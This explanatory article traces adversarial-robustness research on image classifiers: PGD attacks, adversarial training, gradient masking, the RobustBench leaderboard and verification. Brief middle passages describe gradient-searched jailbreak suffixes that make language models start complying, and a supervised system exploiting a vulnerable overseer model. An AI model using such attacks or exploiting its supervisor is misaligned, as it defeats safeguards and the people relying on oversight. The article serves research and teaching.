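# What Happened to Adversarial Robustness and Distribution-Shift Research on Image Classifiers After the Shift to Language Models

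## What robustness research on image classifiers studied, and when attention moved

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Since AlexNet won the annual ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers fit the adjustable numbers in these networks, called weights, to large collections of labelled pictures. Robustness research studies how classifiers handle pictures unlike those they were trained on. Its two branches cover pictures that somebody has altered on purpose to cause a mistake and pictures that differ for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or a change of season. From about 2014 to 2022, much academic work on AI safety and security dealt with these two problems. Attention then moved to large language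 models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Carlini says nobody would carry out this particular attack, but he takes it as a sign that people can easily make machine-learning models fail in settings that do matter.

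Attacks of this kind are older than the neural networks that made them famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a keynote lecture on twenty years of the subject, starts the history in 2004 with spam filters. It illustrates the principle with a toy filter that gives each word a weight and marks a message as spam when the weights sum to more than zero. "Start" weighs +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" weigh +1 each, so a message with all five words scores +6. The spammer respells two of them as "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and the score drops to +3. Adding the innocent word "campus", which weighs −4, brings the score to −1, and the message gets through.

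In 2013 Biggio and colleagues turned the idea into an optimization problem that also worked on classifiers without such readable weights. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently reported that deep image networks have the same weakness. Many later papers dated the start of the field to 2014, a mistake that Biggio and Fabio Roli corrected as early as 2017 in their survey *Wild Patterns*.

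The attack uses gradients, as training does. To train a network, engineers compute the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjust the weights in many small steps to lower the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the error. Carlini says anyone who can train a model can attack it.

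Researchers still dispute why changes too small to see can fool a classifier. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists several hypotheses, the simplest of which is that small changes add up across many inputs. A 32 × 32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If a model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results, an attacker who shifts every number by 0.03 in the direction that raises the total will raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the total by only about √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.017. The attack therefore has about 55 times the effect of equally visible noise. Real networks are not linear, and Zhang and colleagues record objections to this explanation, but the calculation shows why a model's performance under random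 noise is a poor guide to its performance under attack.

### Threat models and the ℓp ball

A claim that a model is robust means little unless the researcher states the threat model: what the attacker may change, know and want. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, a gray-box attacker has partial access or can send the model queries, and a black-box attacker has only public information. (Most older classifications count query access as black-box.) An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

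What the attacker may change is usually a matter of distance. Write the picture as a list of numbers *x* and the change as a list δ of the same length. The ℓp ball of radius ε around *x* is the set of all pictures *x* + δ for which

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

With *p* = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest single change counts, which gives the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The attacker looks for the δ inside the ball that maximizes the classifier's error on the correct label.

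The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 steps on the original scale. A red value of 200, for example, can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. Hardly anyone would see the difference. But each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture now has 17 permitted values (fewer if it starts close to 0 or 255), so the ball holds up to 17^3,072 pictures (a number with 3,780 digits), too many to check one at a time.

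Researchers therefore run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under that attack. Biggio points out that an adversarial example may exist even when the attack fails to find one, so the reported figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In his talk, Carlini uses a defence from a leading security conference to show how loose this bound can be. The model had 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the published attack made it more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

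The ball is also a stand-in for the set of all changes that preserve a picture's meaning, which is harder to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness to all such changes. Stickers on a road sign, for example, change a few pixels by a large amount and so fall outside the ℓ∞ ball, though drivers would still read the sign correctly. Most researchers kept using the ball anyway because it let them compare methods.

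### Change without an attacker

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It happens without anyone trying to cause a mistake, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs of roads starts to receive photographs taken at dusk. Researchers studying shift therefore measure average accuracy on pictures from the new setting, while those studying attacks look for the worst picture within the permitted set.

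Carlini argues that if a malicious attacker cannot make a model fail, chance will not make it fail either. This is right for the changes the attacker was allowed to make, but not for much beyond them. Fog changes a large share of the pixels in a photograph by far more than 8 steps, so a model with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could still be useless in fog. This is one reason adversarial robustness and distribution shift developed separate benchmarks and, to some extent, separate communities.

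### Why safety researchers took these problems up

AI safety researchers were writing about both problems by 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016, listed distributional shift as one of its five problems. In May 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, published *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a conference report in which Krakovna (2017) noted that adversarial changes to images now survived being printed and photographed. She wrote that an attacker might therefore keep a self-driving car's vision system from recognising pedestrians.

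The field attracted researchers partly because the work was practical to do. Rando and colleagues describe the early problems as well defined, with a clear goal for the attacker, small models, and accuracy on a test set as the measure of success. A doctoral student with one graphics card could train a small classifier, attack it and publish the result. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, counted more than 400 papers in three years at the six leading computer-vision and machine-learning venues. Even at the general machine-learning venues, most of the work used vision models.

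Researchers were also drawn to the problem because it looked like a small version of a larger one. If they could not get a model to tell a cat from guacamole reliably, they had little reason to trust it with anything harder. FAR AI, a safety research group, later explained the connection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for controlling an advanced system use a second model to train or supervise the first. If the second model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, the main system may learn to exploit them. FAR AI rates this risk as high for several of the best-known plans, though it describes the ratings as subjective.

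### When the turn came

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also dates the emergence of large language models to late 2022. In 2023 robustness researchers began to treat chatbots as targets. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and ten co-authors asked whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses when somebody constructs the worst possible input. The co-authors included Florian Tramèr, known for work on adversarial examples, and Pang Wei Koh and Ludwig Schmidt, who had both worked on distribution shift. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack on language models. According to Biggio's summary, it uses gradients to choose a string of text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model begin its answer with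 a phrase of agreement.

The publication record lags behind these events. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers with a language-model keyword stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Biggio divides his own field into "ML security", from 2004 to 2024, and "LLM security", from 2024. Late 2022 is still a fair date for the start of the shift, although that year's papers don't show it. By early 2025 Rando and colleagues were describing their field's move to language models as already complete.

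### How to tell whether a field shrank

A line of research that loses attention may shrink in absolute terms, or it may stabilize, with a settled community working at a steady rate. Language-model research may also absorb its methods or people. These outcomes can overlap, since a field's best ideas may move to language models while a smaller group continues the original work.

Paper counts are the obvious evidence, but they are easy to misread because AI as a whole has grown so fast. Khanbayov and Kurban count 8,733 accepted papers at their five conferences in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. A hypothetical topic that went from 200 papers to 300 over that period would have grown by half, but its share of all papers would have fallen from 2.3% to 1.5%. It would have needed about 453 papers in 2025 to keep its share. Researchers can therefore have more colleagues and more papers in their field than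 ever, even as the topic becomes a smaller part of the conferences.

Other indicators can also mislead. New entries on a public leaderboard may stop because people have left or because they are stuck. The number of teams in a yearly competition is some measure of commitment, since entering takes months of work, but when only ten teams enter, the decisions of two can change the count substantially. Papers lag behind funding decisions, so a grant signed in 2020 can still pay for papers in 2024. A conference may keep a session's title while its contents change completely. Researchers' careers are probably the most direct evidence of absorption, and the hardest to count. Carlini, for example, left Google DeepMind in 2025 for Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

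*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of the first six years of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 0, 0, 6, 5, 8 and 8 papers on "robustness and adversarial" topics from 2021 to 2026. The review ties the growth to jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), whereas older work under the same name consisted of perturbing inputs. The counts alone therefore make the field look newer than it is.

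The same effect appears on a larger scale in *Whose Safety?* (2026), where the combined share of AI safety papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The share on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The paper links the change to the move towards language models. Its early figures need care because it marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, and the 2020 percentages match 6 and 19 papers out of 34. In any case, a rising share for "robustness" doesn't show what happened to research on image classifiers.

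Bekkerman and colleagues traced writing and collaboration habits through 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most trends from before 2023 continued. A decline that began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, must have another cause.

### What the published counts can bear

The best-known count is Carlini's running list of adversarial-example papers on the preprint server arXiv. An earlier count by Biggio and Roli found more than 150 papers in the two years before December 2017. Carlini (2018), on a reading-list page last updated in November 2019, gave the size of his list as "1000+". In a talk from about 2024, he said there had been over nine thousand papers in ten years. The list stopped updating in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a Waseda University research group that now continues the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's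 entries.

These totals show no sign of a collapse after 2022, but they could not reveal one in image research. A cumulative total never falls, the list covers only one preprint server, and Carlini called it unfiltered. Part of the recent growth is probably language-model work, since there is no obvious reason for a list of papers on adversarial attacks to leave out attacks on chatbots.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences, shows how much paper counts depend on the filter. To build it, researchers used a simple statistical classifier to find just over 10,000 arXiv papers that were potentially about adversarial examples. A language model cut these to 1,652 that potentially proposed defences. After a manual check for public code that ran, 40 were left.

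Estimates of the field's share differ. Khanbayov and Kurban find modest, uneven growth for the keyword "robustness" and describe it as diluted within the whole. Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, matched the abstracts of 26,104 papers from three conferences against a word list and reports "steady growth" between 2022 and 2025 for a group of topics that includes robustness, generalization to unfamiliar data, uncertainty and safety. Lin's measure adjusts for the number of papers, so the two results do conflict, though the grouping may account for some of the difference, since "safety" would include language-model papers. Lin also has 4,372 papers for the 2023 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,573 acceptances; for 2024 both have 2,260. Lin's 2023 figure probably includes rejected submissions, which makes any comparison with that year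 unreliable. Khanbayov and Kurban's acceptance counts are more reliable, but their keyword covers every kind of robustness, in text as well as images.

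## Adversarial training and the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that researchers in Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton started in 2020, covers only image classifiers, whereas keyword counts include every other kind of model. Its maintainers run the same attacks on every model presented as robust. The leaderboard shows how fast robust accuracy rose and how many new models arrived each year. Nearly all of its strong entries use some form of adversarial training.

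### Training on the worst case

Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average error on the training pictures as small as possible. Madry's group replaced the error on each picture with the largest error an attacker could cause inside the ball of radius ε:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

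Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, E the average over the training data, and L the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The attacker picks δ to increase the loss, and the engineer then picks θ to reduce it.

The inner maximum is the hard part. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Madry's group settled for an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Most of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For one such picture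 and ε = 8/255, with colour values on the 0-to-255 scale, the procedure is:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 to each of the 3,072 colour values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those values.
3. Move every value by 2, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. Do the same for values below 0 or above 255. (This is the projection.)
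5. Return to step 2, for seven rounds in all.

With step size α, each round sets δ to clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε). Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ ball limits each value separately, so moving one value less doesn't let the attacker move another more. For example, if a red value was 200 in the original and 203 after the random start, three positive gradients in a row move it to 205, 207 and then 209, which step 4 cuts back to 208. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the procedure raises the loss.

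The engineer then adjusts the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered picture. By Danskin's theorem, if δ is the maximizer, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at that δ, so the picture can be treated as fixed. PGD finds a good δ but not necessarily the maximizer, so the theorem motivates this method without guaranteeing that the gradient is correct. Each training step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

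Many people have tried to get the same result from a single large step per picture. This often leads to what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack it sees in training but nothing stronger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way with a budget of 12/255 had 80.23% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.00% under a strong attack. With multi-step training, accuracy falls more gradually as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network trained on ten-step PGD had robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

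### Why early defences seemed to work

Between 2014 and 2018 researchers published many defences that needed less compute than adversarial training and had impressive scores, but most of them failed against properly designed attacks. The usual reason was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A value of 203 then becomes 208, as do 202 and 204. Because such tiny changes to the input don't affect the output, the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. A researcher who tests the model with PGD will report that it resists attack almost perfectly. But an attacker who lowers the value from 203 to 195, within the budget of 8, makes it round to 192, which changes the network's input by 16, twice the budget. To find such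 changes, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which keeps the rounding when classifying but ignores it when computing the gradient.

Randomness also masks gradients. If a defence randomly shifts or resizes each picture, every gradient is noisy, and the attacker has to average over many draws. Some defences solve a small optimization problem each time they classify a picture, for example to "clean" it first, and differentiating through that loop takes a great deal of computation or is impossible in practice.

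Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. Adversarial training was one of the few ideas that survived. Researchers proposing defences responded by writing their own adaptive attacks, but they had little incentive to search hard for one that would break their own defence. Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florian Tramèr and others in which better adaptive attacks broke many of these defences.

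### How RobustBench tests a model

There were benchmarks before RobustBench. The NeurIPS contests in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences at the time. The website RobustML collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to refute them, which didn't happen often enough. Meanwhile, researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two publicly available defences, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become overfitted to those defences.

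RobustBench instead uses AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so nobody has to tune it;
- the same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label;
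- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and changes square patches at random, keeping the changes that help.

The second loss, the ratio loss, deals with a simple form of masking. Suppose a network gives a cat image raw scores of 10 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decisions, but it pushes the probability of "cat" so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. The ratio loss divides the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one (4) by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores (8), which gives 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

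The maintainers' tutorial, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reprints in an index of open-source software, shows how much the choice of attack matters. The tutorial takes 50 test pictures and a network from 2019. The network gets 46 right before any attack. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29. The first part of AutoAttack leaves 27 and the ratio loss breaks one more, which brings robust accuracy to 52%, against 58% for PGD alone. (Fifty pictures is a tiny sample. On all 10,000 the full AutoAttack gives this network 59.53%.)

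Croce and colleagues admit to RobustBench only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and run no optimization loop while classifying. They accept that these rules could bias the leaderboard against unusual defences and say they will lift them when reliable standard tests exist. The rules also exclude some defences with certified accuracy, because many of those use randomness.

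The rules don't catch everything, so AutoAttack flags its own results when they look unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. Carlini, in *Initial Query*, pasted the entire CIFAR-10 leaderboard of early 2024 into a test question for language models. That copy lists 94 defences with notes. Four of them score between 0.00% and 1.35%, no better in practice than a network with no defence. Another, from 2021, added a special block on top of an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. AutoAttack flagged the result, and somebody then tested the new network on adversarial examples built against the original one. The score fell to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network it was supposed to improve.

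MeanSparse, a 2024 technique for making already trained networks more robust, appears six times in the tables that RobustBench publishes with its software. The tables also list what appear to be the same networks without MeanSparse, and in all six cases the version with MeanSparse has lower robust accuracy.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The network from Madry's group has a robust accuracy of 44.04% at 8/255 and scores 87.14% on ordinary pictures. An undefended network scores 0.00% and 94.78%. In 2019 a refined training objective raised robust accuracy to 53.08%, but Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter soon showed that stopping training early could achieve much of this kind of progress. Robust accuracy on test pictures begins to fall partway through training, while it keeps rising on the training pictures. Early stopping alone reached 53.42%.

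That pattern suggests a shortage of data, and adding data raised the record. Also in 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a larger collection, then reached 59.53% by running adversarial training on these and the original 50,000. Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind reached 65.87% in 2020 with a much bigger network and extra pictures. The same design got 57.14% without the extra pictures, so the pictures added nearly 9 points.

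Suitable real pictures are limited, so in 2021 the DeepMind group turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new pictures resembling the training set. Training with a hundred million of these gave 66.10% robust accuracy, about as good as real extra data (66.56%), even though the generator had learned only from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. A plausible explanation is that the generated pictures fill in the space between training examples, where a classifier trained on few pictures can behave badly.

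Nobody beat the record in 2022. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) then reached 70.69% with a better diffusion model and 50 million synthetic images. Image quality clearly mattered, because on a smaller network that both groups used, 20 million of the newer images gave 67.31%, compared with 63.38% from 100 million of the older ones. ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2023) kept the 50 million images, improved the network's design and reached 71.07%.

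Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) hold the current record, 73.71% robust accuracy. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. The laws showed that earlier record-holders had used their computing power inefficiently, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% no matter how much computing power was used.

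Among the entries in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard that used neither extra nor synthetic images, the best score rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in early 2024. Three years of new objectives, schedules and tricks added less than one point. Nearly all the rest of the leaderboard's improvement came from more images, better images and larger networks.

### Why the last points are hard to get

Bartoldson's group also ran a small test in which they showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered and that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their original label, because a change of 8 steps per colour value is sometimes enough to make a tiny, blurry picture of a cat unrecognisable as a cat. The label counted as correct for these pictures is wrong, so a perfect score is neither possible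 nor desirable. If the estimate holds, the room left for improvement on CIFAR-10 is about 16 points rather than 26, but the test was small and I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a different account of the difficulty in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They claim that a network accepts vastly too many pictures as, say, a cat. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible pictures that it assigns to that class with over 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until confidence passes 90%. The resulting pictures often still look like noise to a person.

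They then ask how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along independent directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is exactly 10 when ten variances are equal and the rest are zero. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. The ratio is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network's perceptual manifold. A second measure, which can only underestimate the dimension, gives about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, shows the same gap, and its figures are no different for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters. The paper's title refers to the exponential growth of volume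 with dimension.

If a class fills almost the whole space, every picture is close to it, so a small change can move any picture into the class. Salvatore and colleagues check this in a toy model where the manifold is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises from a few to all 3,072. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, they find that, as predicted, networks with lower-dimensional manifolds have higher robust accuracy, and their manifolds lie further from any given picture. Even the most robust of the 18 remain far from the human figures.

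The correlation is interesting, but it is weaker evidence than the title implies. Adversarial training might produce both the robustness and the smaller manifolds without either causing the other. The 90% threshold also excludes most real cats from robust networks' manifolds, because those networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to the photographs they classify correctly. And the toy model does not reach the scale of actual attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3, well short of 50. The geometry may well explain why adversarial examples are common, but it does not yet provide a way to train a network without them.

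### Fewer models, and then none

As of May 2026, the tables that RobustBench publishes with its software list 75 defended models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 29 for ImageNet at a smaller budget of 4/255. ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. Each model's identifier includes a year, usually that of the first preprint. The counts by year are below, with the number of separate papers in brackets.

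| Year | Best CIFAR-10 score so far | New CIFAR-10 models (papers) | Best ImageNet score so far | New ImageNet models (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 5 (5) | 29.22% | 1 (1) |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 21 (16) | 38.14% | 4 (2) |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 25 (10) | 38.14% | 0 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 10 (5) | 47.60% | 5 (2) |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 7 (5) | 59.56% | 11 (3) |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 7 (4) | 59.68% | 8 (5) |
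| 2025 to May 2026 | 73.71% | 0 | 59.68% | 0 |

The CIFAR-10 count fell most steeply between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Part of the early peak is an artefact because the maintainers launched the site with a backlog, and RobustBench listed 45 defences at the end of 2020. Carlini's fuller copy, which sorts defences by publication date, puts the fall later, with 23 in 2021, 17 in 2022 and 6 in 2023. Conference papers appear months after the work is done, so the two counts are compatible. By either count, language models can't have started the decline, though they may have kept it going.

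On ImageNet, by contrast, the best score rose by more than 20 points between 2020 and 2023, largely with bigger and more modern networks, and 19 of the 29 models on its leaderboard date from 2023 or 2024. The top-scoring model is a Swin-L, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some of the people who stopped competing on CIFAR-10 may therefore have moved to this more realistic dataset.

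The zeros after 2024 need more caution because a model is listed only if somebody submits it and a maintainer processes the submission. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the project's code to around March 2025. Research on robust image classifiers continued, as the papers from 2025 and 2026 in this section show. The zeros may mean that no model beat the record, or that a model did but was never added to the leaderboard.

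A leaderboard without an active maintainer also has less influence on how others test. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the same network scores 51.31% under a fifty-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap of almost 9 points is larger than the entire rise in the CIFAR-10 record from 2020 to 2024. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used PGD and a one-step attack as its main test because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinary models below 10% accuracy and left little to compare. That is reasonable for ranking ordinary models, but the scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

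### Exhausted, or unsolved and unattended

One could read the slow gains as a sign that the benchmark is no longer useful and that researchers have good reason to move on. Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 come from errors in the test, the perturbation ball was always a stand-in for something harder to define, and a high score carries over poorly to other kinds of image change. In the RobustBench tutorial, three adversarially trained networks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% of heavily fogged images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training does help.

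But exhaustion does not explain the results on harder datasets. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is 42.66%. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel only half as much, the top model classifies about 79% of pictures correctly without an attack and 60% under attack. Changes that a person would not notice therefore make it misclassify about two more pictures in ten. Nobody has suggested that people would do as badly on these datasets.

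The more convincing explanation is that robust models became hard to improve and make more everyday mistakes than undefended ones. Rando and colleagues described a field whose early problems suited small models, and a student with a new idea could once hope to top the leaderboard. By 2023, that required a very large network and 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set, and scaling laws predicted slow gains from anything further. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same architecture and finds them 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, a loss few companies would accept to stop an attack they have never seen.

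Judging by the leaderboard, competition for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from ten papers in 2021 to four or five a year, and the decline began before the shift to language models. A small group kept working on ImageNet through 2024, but the tables list no entries after that. The leaderboard covers only image classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself moved to language models.

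## Neural network verification and its annual competition

RobustBench scores a network by attacking it, so a stronger attack could always lower the score. Neural network verification removes that uncertainty for one network and one set of inputs at a time. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network has a stated property for every input in the set. It may instead find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

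### What a verifier computes

For an image classifier, the property to verify is usually that the label stays the same everywhere in the ℓ∞ ball around a picture. Suppose the correct label is "cat", and let *f* be the network's raw score for "cat" minus its raw score for "dog". If *f* is positive for every picture in the ball, no permitted change can make the network label the picture "dog". With ten classes, the verifier has to check this for each of the nine wrong labels.

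The verifier can't test every picture in the ball, so it computes a lower bound, a number that *f* provably never falls below. A positive bound proves that *f* is positive throughout the ball, but a negative bound is inconclusive because it may be loose and *f* may still be positive everywhere. Most verification research tries to tighten the bound without using too much time or memory.

### Interval bounds, and splitting the problem

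The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

*f* = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and we want to prove that *f* is always at least 0.05.

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU does not change either value. The smallest possible first term minus the largest possible second term is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so interval bounds establish only that *f* ≥ 0, which is not enough.

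The true minimum is 0.2. Since both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, *f* = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and x₂ is at least 0.1. The interval method doesn't find this minimum because it bounds the two terms separately. Its worst case uses x₁ = 0.4 in the first term and x₁ = 0.6 in the second, but x₁ can't have both values at once.

Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 reduces the error. In the lower half, the sum is at least 0.5 and the difference is at most 0.4, so *f* ≥ 0.1. In the upper half, the sum is at least 0.6 and the difference is at most 0.5, so again *f* ≥ 0.1. The two halves cover every input, so *f* ≥ 0.1 for all inputs, and therefore *f* ≥ 0.05.

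This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds each piece, discards the pieces that already satisfy the property and splits the rest again. It also tests actual inputs, since a single violation ends the search. The choice of which variable to split matters a great deal. In the example, a slice of x₁ of width *w* gives the bound 0.2 − *w*, so narrower slices bring the bound as close to the true minimum as we like. Splitting x₂ at 0.2 doesn't improve the bound, because the lower half still has the bound 0.

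Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. A small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2^3,072 pieces. For larger inputs, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is 0), and once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function. The number of combinations can still double with every neuron whose state is uncertain. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.

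### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, passes linear expressions in the inputs through the network, whereas interval arithmetic passes only pairs of numbers. In the example, CROWN keeps x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as formulas, so the x₁ terms cancel and it finds the exact minimum of 0.2 without splitting.

The approximation comes in when a neuron's input can have either sign. Move the range of x₁ down to between 0.1 and 0.3, and leave x₂ where it was. Now *z* = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and ReLU bends in the middle of that range. CROWN encloses the bend between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve, from 0 at *z* = −0.2 to 0.2 at *z* = 0.2, which makes it 0.5*z* + 0.1. Because ReLU(*z*) never exceeds this line,

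*f* ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.1, which gives *f* ≥ 0.1. Intervals would give *f* ≥ 0, and the true minimum is again 0.2.

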